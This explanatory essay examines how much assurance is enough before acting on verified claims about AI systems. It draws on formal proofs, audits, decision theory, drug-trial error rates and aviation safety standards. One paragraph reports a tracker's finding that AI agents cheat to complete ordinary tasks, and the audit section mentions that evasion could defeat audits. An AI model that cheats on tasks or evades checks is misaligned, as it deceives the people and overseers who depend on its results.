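# How much assurance is enough before acting on verified claims about AI systems

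## Verified claims, confidence and the doubt that remains

Many decisions about artificial intelligence depend on a *claim*, a statement about how a particular system behaves. Before connecting a dosing program to a pump, a hospital wants to know that the program will never give a patient too much of a drug. Before letting a new model onto the market, a government may want to know that it passed its safety tests. *Verification* is any procedure meant to establish a claim, whether formal proof, testing, inspection or audit. All of these procedures leave some doubt, so whoever makes the decision has to judge how much doubt remains and how much is acceptable for that decision. Work on those two judgements comes from decision theory, safety engineering and AI governance.

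Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They distinguished this assessment of likelihood from formal verification in computer science, which aims at mathematical certainty, though only "subject to certain assumptions". California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the looser kind of verification. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies gain the power to check what the companies report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

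### What a proof, a test and an audit establish

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *verification* as confirming, through objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. Verification therefore compares a system with a written *specification*, and can be no better than that specification.

*A proof.* Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a neural network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much of it builds up in the blood. They set out to prove that the concentration never passes a safe limit, however many doses the network gives. The argument turns on one condition, which every dose must meet:

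concentration now + highest rise the new dose can cause ≤ safe limit

If the patient starts below the limit, every dose meets the condition, and each dose comes after the previous one has peaked, the patient stays below the limit indefinitely. The team proved this step in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The solver Marabou looks for any input on which the network would break the condition, and the proof is complete only if none exists. The result covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms.

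Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. This figure comes from observing the model itself, so accepting it doesn't require trusting an equation. But a company that uses it to predict how the agent will behave on its own accounts next year has to assume that its work resembles those scenarios.

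In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and found, among other faults, that the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate. An employer that had come through one of those reviews could truthfully have said that the city had checked its hiring software, but the check was worth less than it appeared.

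"Verified" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits of AI developers into four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend perhaps a few weeks with a system and take the company's statements largely at face value. A sample conclusion at this level is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The system might still have this ability if drawing it out takes more skill or time than the auditors had. The highest level, which was not feasible when the paper was written, would add tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. A wholly new method of evasion could defeat even this level, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that "No verification regime provides absolute guarantees".

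Verification supplies *assurance*, the evidence and argument that give grounds for confidence in a claim. NIST's similar definition, adapted from an international standard, refers to grounds for "justified confidence".

### Confidence in a claim, and the probability inside it

*Confidence* is the probability that a careful assessor gives to the claim being true, and *doubt* is one minus confidence, so 97% confidence leaves 3% doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, stress that such a figure is a subjective judgement. It cannot be measured directly, though measurements such as a run of failure-free tests can inform it.

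Confidence in a claim can be confused with a probability stated in the claim itself. One assessor may be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, while another is only 60% confident. These percentages describe how well the evidence supports the claim, not how often the system fails. Claiming a lower failure rate does not raise confidence that the claim is true.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference between a claim and confidence in that claim with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for the whole of tomorrow. Suppose that one in twenty of the forecaster's past predictions of sun was wrong, and that the past is a fair guide to the future. The forecaster could then add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast." The 95% applies to the forecasting process and the reasons behind it. The forecast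 is separate and can contain its own probability, as in a prediction that it will rain on fewer than one day in ten this summer.

The analogy with forecasters is good, but it overstates how well an assessor of AI systems can check their own confidence. Forecasters make a prediction every day and learn the next day whether it was right. Someone judging a safety claim about a new kind of system rarely has twenty earlier claims of the same sort to compare it with, so they have to arrive at the 95%, or whatever the figure is, in some other way.

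Safety engineers have long distinguished between how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby ask for both judgements about a critical system. For an aircraft, the assessment might be that the probability of failure is below one in a billion per hour, held with 95% confidence, which means expecting such assessments to be wrong about one time in twenty.

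A developer can to some extent trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may make a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept less confidence in the argument for it. Or the developer may claim only that the chance of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage, which is easier to support. How safe the deployed system is likely to be depends on both the claimed level of risk and the confidence in the claim, so neither is much use alone. Other claims, such as "This network never gives an overdose", contain no probability, so the confidence level has to reflect all the uncertainty about them.

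Some writers distrust numerical confidence because it suggests more precision than the assessor has. Bloomfield and Rushby offer one historical case for using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people involved in the decision understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated how much was unknown. Still, anyone who accepts a large possible loss for a modest gain is already acting as if the doubt were small, and writing the figure down at least lets others challenge it.

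### Chance, ignorance and two kinds of doubt

An engineer who knows exactly how often a sensor fails still can't say how many sensors will fail on a given mission, because that depends on chance. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the evidence for the failure rate is good. They hold that money and effort can reduce both kinds but eliminate neither. They also sensibly suggest stating chance as a rate within the claim and letting confidence in the claim reflect lack of knowledge.

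One form of missing knowledge is *model uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the description of the system and its surroundings used in the verification fits reality. The vancomycin proof treats the human body as a single well-mixed volume that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. More accurate models with several compartments exist, but Sirman and colleagues chose the simple one because they could prove things about it. If a patient's body handles the drug differently, the patient may get too much even though the theorem is true. A test environment can also differ from its description. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) recounts an Anthropic evaluation in which the prompt described the test machines as offline when they had a live internet connection.

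An accurate description can also leave out what matters. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the implementation against its safety requirements, and that the failures came from the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the safety work had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

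*Logical uncertainty* is doubt about what follows from what is already known, including whether a proof or calculation is correct. Probabilities can apply even to mathematics, where the answer is fixed, because a person can know every digit of a very large number without knowing whether it is prime. The vancomycin proof is also subject to this doubt. It takes Marabou's result about the network as an axiom in Rocq, so Rocq would not catch an error caused by a bug in Marabou.

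The same paper contains a smaller and more instructive error. The formula for the rise in concentration multiplies a fraction by the difference between two exponentials. The exponentials may be irrational numbers, which the specification language cannot express, so the team replaces them with approximations calculated outside it. The approximations must err in whichever direction overstates the concentration, and that depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it. The paper reverses the signs for the two cases. When absorption is faster, the fraction and the difference are both positive, but the paper lists both as negative. Anyone who followed the printed rule would understate the concentration, though only by the size of the approximation error. The code may well use the correct rule. Either way, a few lines of algebra are enough to check the rule, and blood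 samples would not help.

Separating model uncertainty from doubt about the proof is useful in practice because each needs a different remedy. Better measurements of patients reduce model uncertainty but don't correct a faulty derivation. A second proof checker can help catch that fault, though it leaves model uncertainty unchanged.

### The four options

A person with a verified claim and some remaining doubt has more choices than yes and no.

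- **Act** on the claim as it stands.
- **Buy more assurance** first, in the form of further tests, a second proof or a deeper audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more.
- **Act on a smaller scale**, so that a mistake costs less. An AI developer may, for example, give only certain customers access to a model.
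- **Wait**, and leave things as they are for now. A flat refusal is waiting with no end date.

Waiting also carries risks. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench a policy that doesn't work if they make a rule too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they make it too late. California's law is partly an attempt to use the wait to generate evidence for later decisions.

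### A running example: an AI controller for power lines

A grid operator is considering whether to let an AI controller switch power lines on and off for a year. Researchers already train neural networks for a similar task, choosing which lines to shut off in areas prone to wildfire, where operators sometimes cut power to lines that might start a fire. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that calculating the best choice exactly takes more than 15 hours on a test network of 118 nodes, while operators of real grids have less than a day to decide. The researchers trained neural networks to predict good choices quickly, then searched for the conditions under which those choices would cut off the most customer demand, even after the control room had adjusted its generators to limit the damage.

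Their search always found larger losses than random sampling did, so random tests alone can understate the worst case. But the largest loss the search finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, and an operator needs an upper bound for safety. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes methods for certifying bounds on how far a neural network's decisions can violate operating limits, including limits on the flow through lines.

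In the example the vendor has gone further, and offers a machine-checked proof that no command from the controller overloads a line in the vendor's model of the grid. The operator's decision depends on a slightly different claim, that no command will overload a line in the real grid during the year. The payoffs, in dollars, are these:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Let the controller run for the year | gain of 10 million | loss of 990 million |
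| Don't act | 0 | 0 |

The figures are invented and keep the arithmetic simple. As in many real decisions about safety, the possible gain is modest and the possible loss is very large.

The operator faces both model uncertainty and logical uncertainty. Model uncertainty remains because the vendor's model may have the wrong capacity for a line, or omit something that happens on the real network in a heatwave. The proof checker may also have a bug, or the vendor may have made a mistake in a step the checker did not cover, which are sources of logical uncertainty. The operator can still switch the controller on across the grid, pay a second team to examine the model and the proof, let the controller run a few lines in one district, or keep the present procedures for another year.

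## Setting the confidence target from the costs of being wrong

Before switching the controller on, the grid operator can work out its *confidence target*, the lowest confidence at which acting on the claim is better than not acting. The target depends only on what the operator stands to gain and lose. The operator then judges whether the vendor's proof justifies that much confidence.

### Deriving the target

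Call the operator's confidence in the claim *p*, the gain if the claim is true *B*, and the loss if it is false *L*. Acting brings in B with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so its average value is

pB − (1 − p)L

Not acting is worth nothing in the example, so acting is better whenever pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(L + B) > L, and therefore

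p > L / (L + B)

For the grid, acting on a true claim gains 10 million (B) and acting on a false one loses 990 million (L), so the target, L/(B + L), is 990/1,000, or 99%. An operator who was 97% sure would lose 20 million on average by acting, because the expected gain is 9.7 million (97% of 10 million) and the expected loss is 29.7 million (3% of 990 million). If acting on a false claim cost 99,990 million instead, the target would be 99.99%.

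Raising the confidence target from 99% to 99.99% cuts the doubt the operator can tolerate by a factor of 100, from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Tolerable doubt is B/(L + B), where B is the gain and L is the loss. When the loss is much larger than the gain, this is roughly B/L.

Leaving things as they are usually causes losses too, and when it does, the zeros in the bottom row of the operator's table are wrong. Let *G* be how much better acting is than not acting if the claim is true, and *H* how much worse it is if the claim is false. The same algebra gives a target of *H*/(*H* + *G*). Suppose the present procedures lose 5 million a year whether or not the claim is true. Acting is then 15 million better if the claim is true and 985 million worse if it is false, so the target falls to 98.5%.

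People who want to deploy an AI system often point out that the people or machines it would replace make mistakes too. That is a legitimate reason to lower the confidence target, but only slightly when the stakes are this lopsided. 90% confidence would be enough only if the present procedures lost at least 90 million a year.

A claim can also be false in more than one way. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives a rule for any number of possibilities, in which one multiplies the confidence in each by the difference that acting would make there, adds the results, and acts if the sum is positive. Suppose a false claim about the grid means either a brief overload costing 90 million or a long blackout costing 1,890 million. If the two are equally likely, the average loss is 990 million and the target stays at 99%. If the brief overload accounts for nine-tenths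 of the doubt, the average loss is 270 million and the target is about 96.4%. So whoever sets the target needs to know which kinds of failure verification has not ruled out, as well as how much doubt remains.

Dollars are only a rough measure of value, as the philosopher Jeffrey also pointed out. Someone of moderate means who is 80% sure of something should be happy to bet a dollar on it at even odds, but should probably not bet a thousand. If losing $990 million would bankrupt the operator, L should be more than 99 times B, and the target should be higher than 99%.

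Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when a disease is probable enough to treat, and call it the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) counts the model among the most significant advances in medical decision-making, but criticises the original version for not explicitly accounting for the decision-maker's values. In the grid example, B and L represent those values, and the operator needs a source for them.

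### Whose judgement of the costs?

Philosophers of science argued over this in the 1950s, when many held that ethical judgements had no place inside science. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely verifies them. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have decided that the evidence was strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

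Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they had chosen that probability, if they had chosen one, and whether they had ever considered the question in these terms.

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging whether evidence is good enough by reporting a probability and letting others decide whether it is high enough. A scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has already judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough.

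Jeffrey still argued for reporting a hypothesis's probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. In his example, a laboratory has sampled a batch of polio vaccine and found no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. Both rely on the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus", but the confidence that justifies injecting the monkey may not justify injecting the child. A laboratory that only accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore fail one of them, even if it adopts the strictest standard, because that standard is wrong for the vet. The laboratory should give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences.

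Jeffrey answered Rudner's objection by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He did not think this settled the matter, and he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. The objection also matters in practice, because an assessor who reports 99.2% when 98.7% was equally defensible has in effect made the grid operator's decision.

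*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to choices that Jeffrey's reply doesn't cover. Long before scientists have a result to report, they make uncertain choices about which method to use, how to classify the data, and which background assumptions to use in interpreting them. Each choice can be wrong, and the errors have consequences outside science. Decision-makers cannot weigh those consequences themselves if they never learn that anyone made a choice.

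Her main case is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, which Dow Chemical's toxicologists published in 1978 and which became central to regulation. The researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. At the middle dose, they counted tumours in these numbers of rats:

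| Reading | Rats with liver tumours, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 20 |
| 1980 | 27 |
| 1990 | 9 |

Nobody had repeated the experiment. The seven pathologists who read the slides in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because an expert would recognise slides from the two higher doses by their liver damage.

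All three readings found significantly more tumours at the middle dose than in untreated rats, so the disagreement did not undermine the evidence that dioxin causes cancer in rats. A regulator also needs to know how dangerous a small dose is, and assumptions mattered more for that question. The study found no significant increase at the lowest dose, which could mean that small doses are harmless or only that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1% rise in cancer. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

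On Douglas's account, values help decide which error is worse when the evidence could lead to either, but wanting something to be true is still a bad reason to believe it.

### Dividing the work between verifier and decision-maker

Verifying an AI system involves choices like the pathologists'. Before reporting how often an agent cheats, somebody has to decide which borderline runs count as cheating. In the grid example, somebody has to decide whether the model should include a once-in-fifty-years heatwave.

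Jeffrey seems right about the final decision and Douglas about everything before it. The operator, or whoever answers for the people the grid serves, should supply the gains and losses, and should tell the verifier beforehand what the result is for. The verifier should report a confidence figure along with the judgement calls that affect it. "We are 99.3% confident, or 98.6% if you count extreme heatwaves" is much more useful to an operator with a 99% target than either figure alone, because the target is met only if extreme heatwaves are left out. The word "verified" alone is less useful than either figure, since it means that the evidence cleared a threshold that someone else chose, perhaps for a decision with lower stakes.

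A verifier who knows that the stakes are high may also be tempted to report a lower probability than they believe. If they believe 99.5% but report 98% to be careful, the operator turns down a good controller, because the operator's target already allows for the large loss and the lower figure counts it again. Erring towards safety does no harm in a proof, however. The vancomycin team's rounding has to overstate the drug concentration, and if the proof still goes through, the patient is safe by a slightly wider margin.

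Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging how critical the decision is as well as how critical the system is. One proof about a controller might support several decisions, and each needs its own confidence target. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion that scientists make value judgments in the case of those who advise policymakers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. A minister, for example, cannot easily ask the assessors how their figure would change under each of forty assumptions.

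### A calculation with real costs: drug trials

Medical researchers have done this calculation with measured costs. In a conventional trial for the FDA, the agency that approves drugs in the United States, an ineffective drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what that percentage would be if the aim were to do patients the least harm on average.

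They modelled a trial with two equal groups, one taking the drug and the other a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either improves the measured outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, or does nothing and has side effects. They gave each possibility a 50% probability. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. They took the costs of both errors from a large study of ill health in the United States in 2010, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death).

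Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from side effects at 0.07 per patient. To measure each disease's severity, they added the deaths it causes to the years people live with disability from it, with each year weighted by how bad the disability is, and divided the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. They also counted harm during the trial, since some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one. Then they searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

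| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the conventional 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

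These percentages are a test's error rates, but confidence targets follow from the same losses. For pancreatic cancer, the loss from wrongly approving a drug (L) is 0.07 and the loss from wrongly rejecting one (B) is 0.71. The target, L/(L + B), is therefore 0.07/0.78, so a regulator should approve a drug that has even a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer the target is about 58%. Both targets are far below the grid operator's 99% because a useless drug does a dying patient little harm compared with the large benefit of a good one.

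The best error rate for a trial can rise sharply even when the confidence target stays the same. If pancreatic cancer drugs have a 60% chance of working before the trial instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The target is still 9% because the costs haven't changed. The error rate can rise because a drug that starts further above the target needs less evidence from the trial to remain above it.

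The model's estimates of harm are more doubtful. It counts the harm of rejecting an effective drug as the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it, although an "effective" drug improves the outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the confidence target would rise from 9% to about 50%. It still seems right that regulators should demand less certainty for deadlier diseases with no good treatment, but how much less depends on the share of the burden an effective drug would remove, which we cannot get from the 2010 data.

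Regulators have begun to allow such calculations. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 lets a company define a trial's success as reaching a required probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a worthwhile size, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026). The guidance also lets companies base success on the consequences of each kind of error, but the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that it covers this option in a single, very general paragraph.

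The calculation also depends on whose costs go into it. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives could estimate them and advise the FDA, which would still make the decision. An agency deciding alone may use its own costs without noticing. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece critical of the FDA, argues that approving a bad drug produces victims whom newspapers can name, while the people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". An AI developer's private costs may well favor too little caution, since a delayed release affects its accounts immediately and much of the harm from a bad one falls on other people.

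### Where the rule strains

In the drug example, the patient who might benefit is also the one who might suffer, but the people in a blackout never agreed to try out a new controller. Suppose that of the 990 million, the operator would pay 90 million and its customers would bear the rest. An operator that counted only its own losses would set its target at 90%, not 99%. Counting everybody's losses corrects that error, but the sum can still come out positive because millions of people each save a few dollars while a few people on home ventilators die. Many would say that the savings do not justify the deaths, however large the total. The formula does not account for this objection, so it has to be addressed by a separate condition, such as consent, compensation or a limit on the risk to any one person.

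Average outcomes are a less reliable guide when a loss can't be undone. An operator that acts on a hundred such claims, each with exactly 99% confidence, can expect 99 gains of 10 million and one loss of 990 million, so it breaks even on average. But if the doubts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one claim is false, and if the resulting loss destroys the operator, it never collects the later gains. Acting may also remove the option to decide later with better information. If the option to decide next year is worth 4 million, not acting is worth 4 million rather than zero, and the target rises to 99.4%. The rule can therefore account for irreversibility, but only if the calculation includes the lost later gains and the value of waiting.

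The rule gives no usable target if the loss L has no upper limit, which is how some people regard human extinction. As L grows, the target approaches 100%, which no evidence can reach, so under the rule no one could ever act. If not acting could also lead to an unlimited loss, as it might when a rival would build something worse, the rule compares two infinite losses and gives no answer. A usable target therefore requires a finite value for the loss, and people who differ a thousandfold on that value will differ about a thousandfold on how much doubt is tolerable.

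Even when losses are finite, a remote possibility can determine the result of the whole calculation. Jeffrey's example is Socrates, who defends searching for knowledge even if success is unlikely. If knowledge has a value of 1,000 and wasted effort a value of −1, the search is worthwhile even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Pascal's wager on the existence of God has the same structure.

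In the grid example, suppose an expert says that if the claim is false, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cascading collapse costing 10 trillion dollars. That adds 10 billion dollars to the average loss, more than ten times the rest of it, and raises the target to 99.91%. If the expert had said one in ten thousand, the target would be 99.5%. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart, yet the second allows more than five times as much doubt. Similarly, an enthusiast can lower the target by mentioning a small chance of a cure for cancer.

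Douglas proposes to stop this by disregarding errors that have almost no chance of happening, as people disregard meteorites. That works for a pedestrian but less well for a planetary defence agency, because whether a probability is negligible depends on what it is a probability of. It is better to calculate the target with and without the remote scenario. If the target changes, the decision depends on that scenario, which then needs evidence of its own.

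Often nobody can estimate L, but the decision-maker can still use the rule to work out how large a loss would be too large. Acting with confidence p is worthwhile only if L is less than B × p/(1 − p). An operator who is 99.9% confident of gaining 10 million only needs to judge whether a false claim could cost more than 9,990 million, and a rough answer may be enough. Montazerhodjat and Lo similarly worked out what kind of disease would justify the conventional drug trial's standards. They found that a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of passing an effective drug would be ideal for a disease of severity 0.02 with about 17,500 sufferers. None of the 25 major causes of death they studied fits that description.

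An operator who refuses to estimate costs still acts on an assumption about them. If they switch the controller on at 97% confidence, they are acting as if the loss could not exceed about 323 million. Rudner warned that people who ignore such value judgements still make them, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

### Fixed ceilings and worst-case rules

One alternative is a fixed ceiling on risk. US regulators, for instance, have treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as the acceptable limit for some chemicals. A ceiling protects people who did not choose the risk, and promises of large benefits to others cannot justify exceeding it.

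A ceiling's strength is that it ignores benefits, but this is also the main objection to it, because the limit will sometimes be absurd. The 2.5% error rate in drug trials is a ceiling of sorts, and it may keep useful drugs from people with pancreatic cancer. Someone also still has to decide how sure to be that the risk is below the ceiling, and the hundredfold disagreement over dioxin shows how much can depend on the model. For losses that fall on bystanders, it seems best to require the controller both to meet the confidence target and to keep the risk to any one household below a limit set beforehand.

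Worst-case rules don't use probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, running the controller loses 990 million and not running it loses nothing, so under this rule the operator must refuse to run it, even with 99.9999% confidence. Minimax can also lead to incautious choices. If the present procedures could conceivably start a wildfire costing 2,000 million, the operator must switch the controller on, even if they think the claim about it is almost certainly false.

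Jeffrey objected that someone who follows minimax behaves as if nature were malevolent and had studied their preferences. He allowed that a person might do well to be as cautious as possible in some situations, but said nobody had explained which ones.

A milder version compares *regret*, the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, uses the largest possible regret to judge rules for choosing medical treatments from sample data. This at least counts missed benefits as losses. But the grid operator, with no more data to come, would again refuse whatever its confidence, because acting wrongly carries a regret of 990 million and refusing wrongly a regret of 10 million.

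Pessimism about the confidence figure is more useful than pessimism about the outcome. Suppose careful assessors, using different but defensible assumptions, put their confidence in the controller anywhere from 98.5% to 99.8%. If the target is 99%, an operator who acts only when the lowest figure is above the target will not switch the controller on. The operator could switch it on if the lowest figure were 99.2%, but could never do so under minimax.

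## Targets already in use in engineering, arms control and AI companies

The grid operator derived its 99% target from its own gains and losses. In most dangerous industries, regulators and standards bodies already set targets by limiting how often a system may fail. These limits don't specify how sure anyone must be that a system meets them, and very few institutions have set a numerical requirement for that confidence.

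### Aviation: one failure in a billion hours

For large passenger aircraft, regulators require the probability of each type of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. According to their guidance, there was historically about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, a number they admit is arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of that limit. They therefore based the target on the past safety record of aircraft, not on weighing the harm of a crash against the benefits of flying.

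For hardware, an engineer can often calculate whether a design meets the target. If either of two independent pumps can do the job, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. Software fails when a situation arises that its designers got wrong, rather than by wearing out, and a second copy of the same program fails in the same way. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, therefore prescribes development work. Engineers assign the software a level based on the worst effect an error in it could have, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives they must meet.

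| Software level | Worst effect of an error | Highest probability allowed for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

A typical objective is to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. At level A, someone other than the author must confirm 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with two of the 26 at level D. Testing also becomes more thorough from level C to level A. Level C tests must run every statement in the program, and level B tests must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program cuts the power if a line is hot and its load is rising. Level B needs only two tests,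 one that cuts the power and one that doesn't. Level A needs three: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

None of this measures a failure rate, and DO-178C expressly rules out treating a software level as one. The probabilities in the table apply to the aircraft's failures, while the objectives apply to the software's development. The link between them is a judgement that failures with worse consequences deserve more work to prevent.

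### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises. It has four safety integrity levels, each of which limits how likely the equipment is to fail. The limit applies to each time the equipment is needed if it acts only occasionally, and to each hour of operation if it works continuously.

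| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when called on | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The standard does state a required confidence in one place. Under one of its two routes for hardware, the designers must keep improving the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its failure target. For software, the standard prescribes techniques instead. For example, it recommends formal proof at levels 2 and 3 and "highly recommends" it at level 4.

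The grid operator can convert these levels into yearly chances of failure. A year has 8,760 hours, so a controller at the worst end of level 2, with one dangerous failure per million hours, has a 0.9% chance of failing dangerously during the year. That would just meet the 99% target. At the worst end of level 4, the chance is about 0.009%.

Now suppose the operator is only 95% sure that the controller deserves its certificate, and thinks that a controller with an undeserved certificate has a 20% chance of causing an overload within the year. That possibility adds one percentage point to the estimated chance of an overload, bringing the total to 1.8% for a level 2 controller and 1.01% for a level 4 controller. Both miss the target. Paying for a failure rate a hundred times lower reduces the total by less than half, because the doubt about the certificate remains.

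### Whether prescribed work justifies the number

Barrett and colleagues call this kind of assessment indirect, because a developer shows that it followed a standard and takes the probability of failure from that standard. This is attractive because no feasible amount of testing can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. However, it is doubtful that following the standard justifies the probability assigned to it.

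The best evidence for it is aviation's record. Commercial jets fly tens of millions of hours a year, or roughly a billion hours in two decades. The target would have allowed about a hundred serious accidents from system failures in that time. Yet failures to verify the implementation have caused none, although, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, verification consists mostly of code review, static analysis (checking code without running it) and testing, with very little formal proof. They describe these methods as slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them.

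The record doesn't show which parts of the work prevent accidents, however. Level A covers failures that must be a hundred times rarer than those at level B, but it adds only two objectives, along with more independent checking and stricter tests. Nobody has measured whether these additions reduce the failure rate a hundredfold, and it would be surprising if they did so exactly. Trained pilots and backup systems also catch errors before they become accidents. The record is therefore good evidence that the whole practice can be trusted when engineers apply it to familiar kinds of aircraft software, but much weaker evidence that a particular program fails less than once in a billion hours.

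Even the weaker inference mostly fails for neural networks. The code that runs a network consists largely of repeated multiplication and addition, so a single input can exercise nearly every line. Tests can therefore reach full coverage while revealing almost nothing about the millions of learned numbers that determine what the network does. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. They do not build it line by line to a full specification of its behaviour, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a company rents a model, the supplier may also update it without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one that passed the assessment.

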